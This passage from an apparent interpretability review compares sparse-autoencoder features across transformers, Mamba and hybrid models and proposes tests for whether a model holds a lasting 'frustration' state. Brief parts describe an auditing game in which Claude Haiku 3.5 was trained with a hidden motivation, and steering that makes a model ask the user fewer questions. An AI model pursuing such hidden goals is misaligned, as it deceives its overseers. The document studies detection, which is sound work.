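2. They trained one pair of adapters per model. One adapter helps turn the model's activation into a list of 3,072 numbers in the shared space, and the other helps turn it back. Training rewarded the system for rebuilding the model's own activation, for rebuilding the other models' activations on the same text, and for placing the lists for the same text close together.
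3. They froze the shared space and trained one TopK SAE in it, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time.
4. They fitted a pair of adapters for a fifth model, OLMo-2 7B, and applied the SAE to it unchanged.

To compare two models on the same text, Kim and colleagues divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either, a ratio known as the Jaccard overlap. If each model has 32 active features and 24 are shared, the overlap is 24 / (32 + 32 − 24) = 0.6. Overlaps between the first four models ranged from 0.591 to 0.614, and overlaps with OLMo ranged from 0.602 to 0.613. Random sets of features would have an overlap of about 0.001.

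Kim and colleagues also checked single features by comparing the texts that activated a feature most in each model. Among 590 candidate features, the median overlap was 0.569. For two lists of equal length, that means about 73% of the texts on each list are also on the other. The candidates are less than 2% of the dictionary, and Kim and colleagues do not explain how they chose them, so the median is not an estimate for the whole dictionary. Their two example features, for cardinal numbers (0.85) and nationalities (0.82), are in the top tenth of the candidates.

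Much of the agreement follows from the training. Any SAE will give two models similar features if their lists for the same text are nearly identical, and Kim and colleagues fitted OLMo's adapters to make its lists match the average of the other four models' lists. The SAE was not trained on OLMo, and OLMo needed no new SAE, but it did need its own adapters to translate its lists into the space where the SAE worked. Fitting adapters to a copy of OLMo with random weights would show how much overlap the fitting alone can produce.

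Fitting can't align every pair of models. Before building the space, Kim and colleagues fitted a simple linear map between Llama and each of nine other models, and tested how often the activation nearest to the translated one, among 4,096 candidates, was the correct one. Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo succeeded about 99% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the researchers left them out. The four successes are evidence about those models, but the later results apply only to models that had already passed this test, which more than half of the candidates failed.

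The shared SAE is also less accurate than one made for a single model. When its reconstruction replaced OLMo's activation, next-token prediction loss rose by 0.398, compared with 0.128 for OLMo's own SAE. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 93.8% of the benefit, but they measure the benefit against setting the activation to zero. The same generous baseline made GPT-4's SAE look almost perfect.

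### Running one model on another's activation

Information that is readable in the shared space can still be lost when activations are translated into another model's. A probe trained on the other four models separated positive from negative sentiment in OLMo with an AUC of 0.968 in the shared space. Kim and colleagues then translated OLMo's activations into Qwen2.5 7B's and gave them to a tool that describes Qwen's activations in words. A classifier that sorted these descriptions into nine kinds of text recognised only 6% of the sentiment texts, compared with 92 to 98% for the first four models.

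They did not steer with individual features of the shared SAE, so it is unknown whether feature 19,604, for cardinal numbers, has the same effect in OLMo as in Llama. To test whether one model could use another's whole activation, they translated the first model's activation for the last token of a text, inserted it halfway through the second model's layers, and let the remaining layers predict the next token. The result matched the second model's usual prediction 72 to 88% of the time. It matched the first model's usual prediction about as often as the two models normally agree, roughly 60 to 70% of the time.

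Each receiving model also kept its usual answer about its own identity. Given a prompt about which AI model it is, Qwen normally answers that it is Qwen, and Llama answers that it is not an AI model. With Llama's activation in its upper layers, Qwen still answered that it was Qwen. With Qwen's activation, Llama still denied being an AI model, then called itself a language model in the same sentence.

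Kim and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token only, so the receiving model could still attend to its own keys and values for the rest of the prompt. Anything the first model had stored at earlier tokens was not transferred. The result therefore doesn't rule out transferring the part of a state that underlies a self-description.

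## Transformers and Mamba: features under different designs

The models that Kim and colleagues connected are all transformers, so they all keep earlier text in the same kind of memory. Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention and uses a different kind of memory. Even so, most SAE features in a small transformer have a fairly close counterpart in a Mamba model of similar size. This is weak evidence about whether a lasting state would carry over, because the SAEs in that comparison were applied to the residual stream, whereas Mamba carries information from token to token in a separate state.

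### A growing record and a fixed-size state

A transformer stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Each Mamba layer instead has a state, a set of numbers that stays the same size however long the text is. In simple form, the layer updates its state at each token like this:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input for the current token, and h_(t−1) is the state after the previous token. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, and B_t sets how much of the new input is added. The layer then computes y_t = C_t h_t and uses y_t to compute what it adds to the residual stream. A_t and B_t depend on the current input, so the model can keep more of its state at some tokens than at others.

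The running value in a Persistent SAE follows the same kind of rule, but it decays at a fixed rate and is part of the SAE, whereas Mamba's state is part of the language model. If A_t stayed at 1 while Mamba processed the tax forms and no new input entered the state, Mamba's state would keep everything it held about an earlier insult.

A fixed-size state can't hold everything. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to rebuild a text from Mamba's final state. With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between the original and the rebuilt text fell from 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens to 66.6 for texts of 256. The rebuilt texts lost numbers most often. On news text, they omitted 50.8% of them with this model and 22.7% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The decoder may have missed information that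 the state still held, so the real losses could be smaller. A mood would also take up much less room than the exact wording of 256 tokens.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with the 24-layer Mamba-130M. The models share a tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, which rules out two common causes of mismatched features. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of each model. They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the most correlated activations.

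The best of nearly 590,000 candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they repeated the search with an equal number of random features of the same sparsity. They also compared Pythia with another Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model.

| Features compared with Pythia's | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features | below 0.20 |
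| Mamba | 0.68 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.73 |
| Same Pythia, SAEs trained again | 0.81 |

The average correlation with Pythia's features is 0.68 for Mamba, 0.73 for a second Pythia model, and 0.81 when only the SAEs differ. Most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba therefore has little to do with their designs, because two Pythia models match only slightly better. Mamba's extra layers gave it more candidate features than Pythia had, which may have raised its average slightly.

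More than 55% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. For over 60% of the features, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best in the second Pythia model. Wang and colleagues also matched individual neurons, but their average correlation was only 0.29.

The best matches were mostly simple features that fire on a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. A feature for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. More abstract features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the matched features shared a theme. For example, a Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual works had a correlation of only 0.36 with a Mamba feature for long words about books, videos and events. Two such features can fire in the same kind of passage but respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers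 the correlation. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

The researchers therefore could not identify any feature that only one design has. A feature for an internal state would probably be abstract, so a moderate correlation would not mean that the other model lacked it. A high correlation would also not show that the two features have the same effect.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose their threshold, a Jaccard overlap of 0.35, from within the narrow range of scores they had observed (0.23 to 0.41). They also had no chance baseline, and two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would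 have an overlap of 0.33.

### Copying a repeated pattern

Wang and colleagues also examined how the two designs complete a repeated pattern. Suppose each word is one token, and a text says "Marie Curie won" and later "Marie" again. A model can predict "Curie" by looking up what followed "Marie" the first time. Researchers call the components that do this an induction circuit.

In a transformer, the circuit mainly uses two attention heads. At "Curie", one head records that the previous token was "Marie". At the second "Marie", the other head uses that record to attend to "Curie" and raises its probability as the next token.

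To find Mamba's version, the researchers replaced internal values with those from a run on slightly different text and measured how far the correct prediction fell. The state in layer 17 mattered most, and the crucial information entered it at "won", the token after "Curie". Mamba layers contain a local convolution, which mixes each token's input with those of the few tokens before it. At "won", this convolution combined "Marie" and "Curie", and the layer wrote the result into its state. The model could then read "Curie" from that state at the second "Marie".

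The algorithm is much the same, but Mamba writes the information about "Curie" one token late. Wang and colleagues call this "off by one" and do not know why it happens. The delay could mislead a researcher who compares what two models store at the same token, because Mamba may not store the matching information until the next token.

### What a fitted map can repair

A fitted map can repair differences in the length and orientation of activations fairly well, except that it tends to lose rare directions.

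Fitting a map between two models requires pairs of activations for the same text, so different tokenizers cause a problem before fitting begins. A map fitted to pairs like those of Jiralerspong and Bricken can work well where both models have processed the same text. But if one model splits a word that the other reads as one token, the map can't create a counterpart for the activation halfway through the word.

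A concept may also form at a different depth. Wang and colleagues found that a feature in layer *l* of Pythia usually had its best match around layer 2*l* of Mamba. The "more or less" feature, for example, was in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba. A map between layer 6 of each model might therefore fail where a map between Pythia's layer 6 and Mamba's layer 12 would succeed. If a model has not yet computed the concept at the chosen layer, an affine map usually can't compute it either, because such a map can only rescale and combine the numbers already there.

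In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the MLP in a layer. A router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their weighted outputs. Like a neuron, an expert generally doesn't correspond to a single concept. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied every expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 topics. An expert's features came from 11.3 topics on average, compared with 1 if they all concerned a single subject and about 16.6 if they were chosen at random.

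A feature in the residual stream can still have a counterpart in a model without experts. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on gpt-oss-20b, which has experts, and a DeepSeek model that doesn't. But the same feature might have different effects in the two models. If the router scores two experts 2.0 and 1.9 for the last place, a steering vector that adds 0.2 to the second score sends the token through the second expert instead of the first. A map fitted to activations doesn't capture that switch. This is an inference from how routers work, and one could test it by steering both models and recording which experts the router selects.

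A map can't supply a concept that the second model never learned from its training data. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same collection, so comparing them can't show how much differences in training data matter. The political features that Jiralerspong and Bricken reported may reflect such a difference, though the researchers make no claim about where those features came from. If the second model did learn the concept but the text used to fit the map rarely mentions it, fitting the map on more relevant text might help.

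### Memory outside the residual stream

A map between two residual streams also can't recover information that is absent from the first one. Suppose the state in one Mamba layer holds two numbers, one for the subject of the text and one for whether the user has been insulting, and stays at (4, 7). While the text is about tax forms, the readout vector C_t might be (1, 0). The layer then reads out 4, and the residual stream receives nothing about the insult. When the user asks how the conversation is going, C_t might be (0, 1), and the layer reads out 7. An SAE on the residual stream would show the insult feature stopping and coming back, although the state held 7 the whole time.

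A transformer can produce the same gap, but it keeps the insult's keys and values at the insult's own token positions. Mamba carries its state through every later token, so a researcher can look for the insult in that state at any point in the tax forms.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran the closest test of this idea, using a Jacobian lens instead of an SAE. The lens estimates how small changes in an activation affect the model's last layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, then lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write. They fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to the state.

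Given a prompt about what lies north of the US state that has the Space Needle, Mamba-2 correctly answers "Canada". The lenses also show "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions. At one layer, "Seattle" is the top word in the model's internal state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 at every layer examined while the model reads "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token.

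Not every concept follows the pattern in the insult example. When Mamba-2 answers a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appears in the residual stream near the end but never reaches the top 100 in the state. Across six kinds of task, reading the state and the residual stream together usually recovered more of the intermediate concepts than reading either alone. For multi-step questions in Mamba-2, the score was 0.48 for the residual stream, 0.56 for the state and 0.68 for both together.

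Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens still ranked in its top five at any layer. In a separate test, they injected a concept and checked whether the model's most likely next word named it.

| Model | Earlier words recovered | Named after injection into the residual stream | Named after injection into the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (transformer) | 2.1, from the residual stream | 2 of 99 | no recurrent state |
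| Mamba-1 | 7.5, from the state | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 6.7, from the state | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 5.9, from the state | 6 of 101 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (hybrid) | 3.1, from the state | 0 of 99 | 93 of 99 |

The word counts show that the state holds some of the earlier text, but not that Mamba has a better memory than Pythia. Pythia's figure leaves out its keys and values. The count also depends on how many layers the researchers read. Reading all 63 available layers of Mamba-1 instead of a small selection raised it from 0.3 to 7.5.

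The injection results are more relevant to self-reports. In Mamba-3 and Nemotron, editing only the residual stream would make it seem that the model could hardly ever name an injected concept. But the prompt started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected one, so the model only had to name the concept. The results therefore don't show whether it would have noticed the injection, which is the step that the gate features control in Gemma 3 27B.

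Wang and Reid's results make it plausible that an SAE on the residual stream could miss a lasting emotional state or persona in Mamba. This is still an inference, because they used no SAEs and studied concepts such as cities.

### Training an SAE on the state

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained SAEs on the state itself. In some recurrent layers, such as the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, the state is a table of numbers. For each token, the layer adds to it a table made by multiplying a key by a value. If the key is (1, 0) and the value is (3, 5), the added table has the rows (3, 5) and (0, 0). A later query of (1, 0) reads back (3, 5), and a query of (0, 1) reads back (0, 0).

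An ordinary SAE feature adds a single list of numbers to the residual stream, so it can't replace one of these tables. Each feature in Young's SAE for Gated DeltaNet is instead a key multiplied by a value. To test a feature, Young substituted it for what the model wrote at a token where the feature fired, then let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, this kept the next-token predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. The figure was 88.1% for Mamba-2-370M, with features adapted to its different kind of state.

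However, features did no better than deletion in RWKV-7, another recurrent model (45.3%), or in the larger Qwen3.5-4B (48%). Fewer than 1% of features reappeared with a different seed, although Young counted a match only at a cosine similarity of 0.9, rather than the usual 0.7. The published examples respond to punctuation near list numbers, parts of new names and factual passages. Failing to find a mood with an SAE like this would be very weak evidence that the state lacks one.

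### Hybrid models

Many newer models combine recurrent layers with attention, so they store earlier context in both a recurrent state and an attention cache. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. For the two mixture-of-experts models among them, it also provides SAEs with four times the ratio of dictionary width to activation width. All of these SAEs take the residual stream as input, so they can detect what a recurrent layer has read out of its state, but not information that stays in the state without being read out.

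SAEs on the residual stream can still be useful in such models. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer and 256 experts in each layer. Yap trained a probe for autonomy on SAE features and turned it into a steering direction. Over 50 tasks, steering reduced the average number of questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised the average number of calls to other tools from 0.30 to 2.10. Directions for four other traits mostly affected the same tendency to act or to ask, so their labels did not fully describe their effects.

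Steering only while the model processed the prompt had a clear effect, though smaller than that of steering throughout. Steering only while it wrote had no detectable effect. Llama's self-ratings showed nearly the opposite pattern, since steering the conversation before the question barely changed most of them.

Yap concludes that how autonomously the model will act is set while it processes the prompt, and that the recurrent layers carry this forward. The attention layers could have carried it too, through stored keys and values. One could test this by undoing the steering's effect on the recurrent state after the prompt while leaving the keys and values alone, then doing the reverse.

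### Diffusion models and the place to look

A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right, recomputing the whole text each time. A lasting state in such a model would have to persist across these steps as well as across the text. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. When Dream filled in the positions it was most confident about first, features in its deeper layers kept changing at positions where the token was already final.

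In the same study, SAEs trained on Dream's base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version did, except at the deepest of the six layers tested. If post-training creates or changes a state mainly in the last layers, the base model's SAEs could miss it there.

Where to look for a lasting state therefore depends on the model's design, although this too is an inference, since none of these studies followed a mood or persona through a recurrent state. Mamba retains earlier text only through its recurrent states and its local convolutions, which cover just the last few tokens. A researcher could adapt the tax-form test by swapping all the recurrent states between the conversation with the insult and the one with the thanks, partway through the identical tax forms. If the later replies also swap, the states carried the difference. In a hybrid model,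 the researcher could swap the recurrent states and the stored keys and values separately.

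## What would establish a lasting state behind a report

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model becomes frustrated when a tool keeps failing, that the frustration outlasts the failures, and that it is why the model later describes itself as frustrated. The researcher has an SAE with 65,536 features for the model's residual stream, and one feature seems to match this state. The example is invented, but each test below addresses a problem from a real study.

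### Defining frustration by its effects

Researchers have to define frustration before they search for it, and the definition should describe its effects. For example, after ten failed tool calls, a frustrated model might give up sooner on a later, unrelated task and rate itself as more frustrated than after ten successful calls. Reading a story about someone else's broken printer should have neither effect. Without such a definition, a researcher can call almost any feature that activates in response to trouble "frustration".

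If the failed calls make no difference to the later task or the rating, there is no lasting effect for a feature to explain. Some features may still fire during the failures, but they would represent tool failure.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of what to study as a hypothesis too. The researcher has assumed that frustration is a single feature, but it might be spread over many features or held in stored keys and values. A definition of frustration based on its effects works in all of these cases, so the researcher can drop the single feature and still pursue the same question.

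### Searching the dictionary

The researcher runs 200 conversations with failing calls and 200 with working ones, then compares every feature's average activity between the two groups. Even if no feature has any real connection to the failures, a 5% threshold passes about 0.05 × 65,536 ≈ 3,277 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076.

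This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, but it is so strict that with 200 conversations in each group, a feature that differs between the groups by half a standard deviation has only about an even chance of passing. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the features that pass. It sets the threshold by rank, so the 100th smallest p-value has to be below about 0.000076. With either method, each conversation should count as one observation, because neighbouring tokens are so alike that counting them separately would make trivial differences look significant.

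In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recount a 2009 experiment that shows what can happen without a correction. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that predicted which photographs were emotional. Méloux and colleagues warn that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The researcher should repeat the whole search with the labels "failing" and "working" shuffled among the conversations, and again on a copy of the model with random weights. If those searches find just as many features, the original list is not evidence of a lasting state.

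Correcting for multiple tests doesn't rule out features that respond to something else the failing conversations share, such as error messages. So the researcher keeps the 20 best candidates and tests them on new conversations with a different kind of failure, perhaps a proof that never works out. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025. A candidate that doesn't pass this second test was either a fluke or tied to the first set of conversations.

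### What a discovery score leaves open

A feature that passes is associated with frustration, but the association doesn't determine what steering with the feature will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove this for a broad class of models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. For example, suppose a researcher has seen only the two-dimensional activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. For an activation (x, y), the model might be computing x or x + 5y. Both fit the data, but adding (0, 1) to an activation changes the output by 0 in the first case and by 5 in the second.

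To find out which, one can look inside the model. The gradient of the output gives its sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate, here (1, 0) or (1, 5), and a single backward pass computes it for one prompt. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an edit as

α = average over prompts of (edit · gradient).

They tested this on four pairs of models and SAEs, using 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97% of cases. The correlation between the feature and the output predicted it correctly in only 17 to 35%. This is worse than chance, probably because the correlation used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that don't fire there.

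In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the best discovery score barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the fact, so it is only an illustration.

For the frustration feature, the researcher could compute α for the tokens in which the model gives up on a task. If α is near zero, the feature may mark the state without contributing to it. But gradients are reliable only for small edits, so the researcher still has to steer with the feature afterward.

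### Seeds, persistence and the moment of reading

Next, the researcher trains several more SAEs with new seeds and looks for the feature in each. Many features do not reappear even for the same model, so failing to find this one is little evidence of whether the model gets frustrated, but it does mean that the feature is the wrong unit to build on. Hu and colleagues point out that an explanation can be stable at a higher level while its parts change, so the researcher can next try the space that related features span in all the SAEs.

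To test persistence, the researcher follows both groups of conversations with the same several hundred words about tax forms and compares the feature's score on that text, before the cutoff is applied. If the difference between the groups disappears, either the feature was tracking the subject of the text or the model rebuilds the state only when it needs it. If the feature also fires after the story about the printer, it probably also represents other people's troubles.

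Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that suggests a further test. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the other half soon restored the activity there, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover during the delay. The researcher could similarly remove the frustration feature for fifty tokens of the tax forms, then stop. If the feature's activity returns, something outside those fifty tokens restored it, most likely earlier keys and values. If it doesn't, the model was probably relying on those fifty tokens to maintain it.

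Researchers have to take all of these readings before they ask the model how it feels, because the question changes the model's activations. If the two groups differ only after the question, the report may describe a reaction to being asked.

### Steering against matched controls

The researcher then steers with the feature while the model processes the tax forms, keeping the text fixed, and stops before the question. The controls should be edits of the same size, using features that fire about as often and as strongly, including some with related meanings, such as "difficulty" or "anger". If the controls have the same effect, it comes from steering in general or from unpleasantness, not from frustration in particular.

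| Effect on the later task | Effect on the self-rating | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up sooner | More frustrated | A state that the report draws on |
| Gives up sooner | None | A state that the model does not report |
| None | More frustrated | A direction for talking about frustration |
| None | None | A marker of the state, or one of several routes |

Even the first row only shows what the feature *can* do. To show that it does this in ordinary conversations, the researcher would remove it after real failures. If failures raise the self-rating by 2 points and removing the feature cuts that increase to 0.5, most of the effect on the report runs through the feature.

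Removing a feature can have little effect even if the feature matters, because other components may compensate. Removal can also exaggerate a feature's importance. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch from singing, but birds that lose the region permanently recover their song. The sudden change had disrupted other regions that had adapted to input from the silenced region. Replacing a feature's activity with its usual average is gentler than setting it to zero, and comparing the two would help to detect this problem.

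### A second model

The researcher should first check whether the second model also gives up sooner after failed calls. If it doesn't, the two models have no common effect to explain, and the comparison can't be evidence against the feature.

If the second model shows the same behaviour, researchers can repeat the whole search there from scratch, or translate the first model's direction through a fitted map and steer the second model with the result. If the fresh search succeeds and the translation fails, the map is probably at fault, as it was for Greek in Gemma. If the translation has the right effect but the search finds nothing, the second SAE is probably missing the feature. If both fail, despite using several SAEs and a map that carries other rare features successfully, that would be reasonable evidence that the second model produces the behaviour in another way.

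All of these tests still rely on SAEs, which could share a weakness. A method that works differently would provide a useful check.

### Translating activations into text

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to compress an activation and then rebuild it, but its compressed form is a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic train two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

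The best evidence that this is useful comes from an auditing game in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Researchers had given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motivation that made it behave oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with an NLA identified the motivation in only 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, but auditors with other tools, including SAEs, succeeded in less than 3%.

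NLAs can also make things up. One described an activation as coming from a text with the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but the text did not contain that phrase. Training rewards a description for identifying the activation, which even a false description can do. This is the main criticism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). If the verbalizer wrote "a calm sea" when, and only when, the model was frustrated, the reconstructor could learn the code and rebuild the activation perfectly.

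Several proposals address this. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks every claim in an explanation separately and measures how well reconstructions match the *wrong* activations, which gives a chance level. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the training reward. Suppose one explanation fits activations that are always −1 or +1, and another fits activations spread smoothly around 0 with the same variance. The usual reward is the same for both, because the best single guess is 0 in each case, with the same expected error. Basing the reward on the whole range of activations that an explanation allows distinguishes them. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this slowed the growth of invented claims during training.

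In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction, rather than to describe the direction. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model. The generated texts activated 89% of SAE features not seen in training. This could be a good way to discover that a "frustration" feature also fires on error codes, but not to find out what the feature does.

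The tax-form design would make an NLA's inventions less of a problem. The researcher could run the NLA on the same tokens in both groups and have a judge count references to frustration or failure without knowing which group each reading came from. Because the tokens are identical, a tendency to invent frustration should affect both groups about equally. A difference between the groups would show that the activation contains something about the earlier failures, but perhaps only a memory that they happened. Compute would limit the number of readings, because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation.

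NLAs are attractive for comparing models because they describe activations in English, which takes the place of a shared coordinate system. A researcher could give one model's description to another model's reconstructor and steer that second model with the resulting activation. But each verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so two verbalizers might use "frustrated" to mean different things.

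### What a model is ready to put into words

The Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid applied to Mamba, starts from the words a model might produce. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they average over many prompts how a small change in an activation h changes the last layer at the same token and at all later ones, which gives a table of numbers, J. Multiplying J by the table W that turns the last layer into scores for words gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction:

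score of a word ≈ (its row of WJ) · h.

Suppose the direction for "stuck" is (0.5, 1), the direction for "tax" is (1, 0), and the activation is (1, 2). The scores are 2.5 and 1, so "stuck" ranks higher, even if the next word is "tax". The averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model write across many contexts, not only in the current one.

Usually no more than 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from such small sets. They compare it with the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for report and reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

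In their most relevant experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its representation for that of another item. They split each concept's direction into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. With edits of the same size, swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from re-entering the J-space in later layers, swapping it had no effect. This is strong evidence that reports depend on the J-space part, and the frustration feature needs the same kind of matched comparison.

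In another experiment, Claude read the same passage after one of two questions. When asked what word comes next, Claude predicted a suitable adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when Claude was asked what part of speech comes next. So the model can use information that is not yet available for it to report, and a question can make that information available. Failing to find frustration in the lens during the tax forms would therefore not rule it out, and finding it there after the question would not show that it had been present in the same form before.

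The lens also needs a single token for each concept, though extensions can handle some phrases, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that the lens finds variables but gives little information about how the model computes them. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, write that recurrent activity sustains the workspace in a brain and that Claude largely lacks such activity. They also note that the ideas in the J-space change abruptly when the topic does, which makes it an unpromising place to look for a mood that lasts from one topic to the next.

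Comparing models is easier here than with SAEs. Any two models with a token for "frustrated" have a direction for it, so researchers don't need to match features or fit a map between them. The same word may still play a different role in each model, so researchers would have to steer both models and compare the effects on the later task.

### Back to individual neurons

A dictionary may not be necessary. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Several groups argued in 2026 that most neurons are clear enough to study directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

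Goodfire, whose SAE features Berg and colleagues used on Llama, has since made the broadest case that neurons are interpretable, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero at each token raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and near misses would be harder.

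Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons that first suggested it. On this view, when a neuron seems to do unrelated things, each meaning has usually developed from the one before. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when their activation is positive and one when it is negative, but calls this figure preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

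Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose inputs look unrelated but which adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

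The main reply so far is that a model needs far more neurons per token than an SAE has active features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on average, while an SAE typically has 32 to 150 active features. The comparison favors the SAE, whose reconstruction may raise loss by more than 2.9%. A model could also need many neurons that each have one clear function. Even then, someone looking for frustration would have far more neurons than SAE features to read at each token.

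Neurons remove the seed problem for a single model, because they are part of the model and don't require training a second network. They are also easy to follow through fine-tuning, since each keeps its position in the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions and used the comparison to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

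Neurons seem to be a poor basis for comparing separately trained models. When Wang, Ge and colleagues matched Pythia with Mamba, neurons corresponded much less closely than SAE features did. A lasting mood might also be a weak signal in many neurons, whereas Tigges and colleagues' results are best for strong activations.

### The case for keeping SAEs

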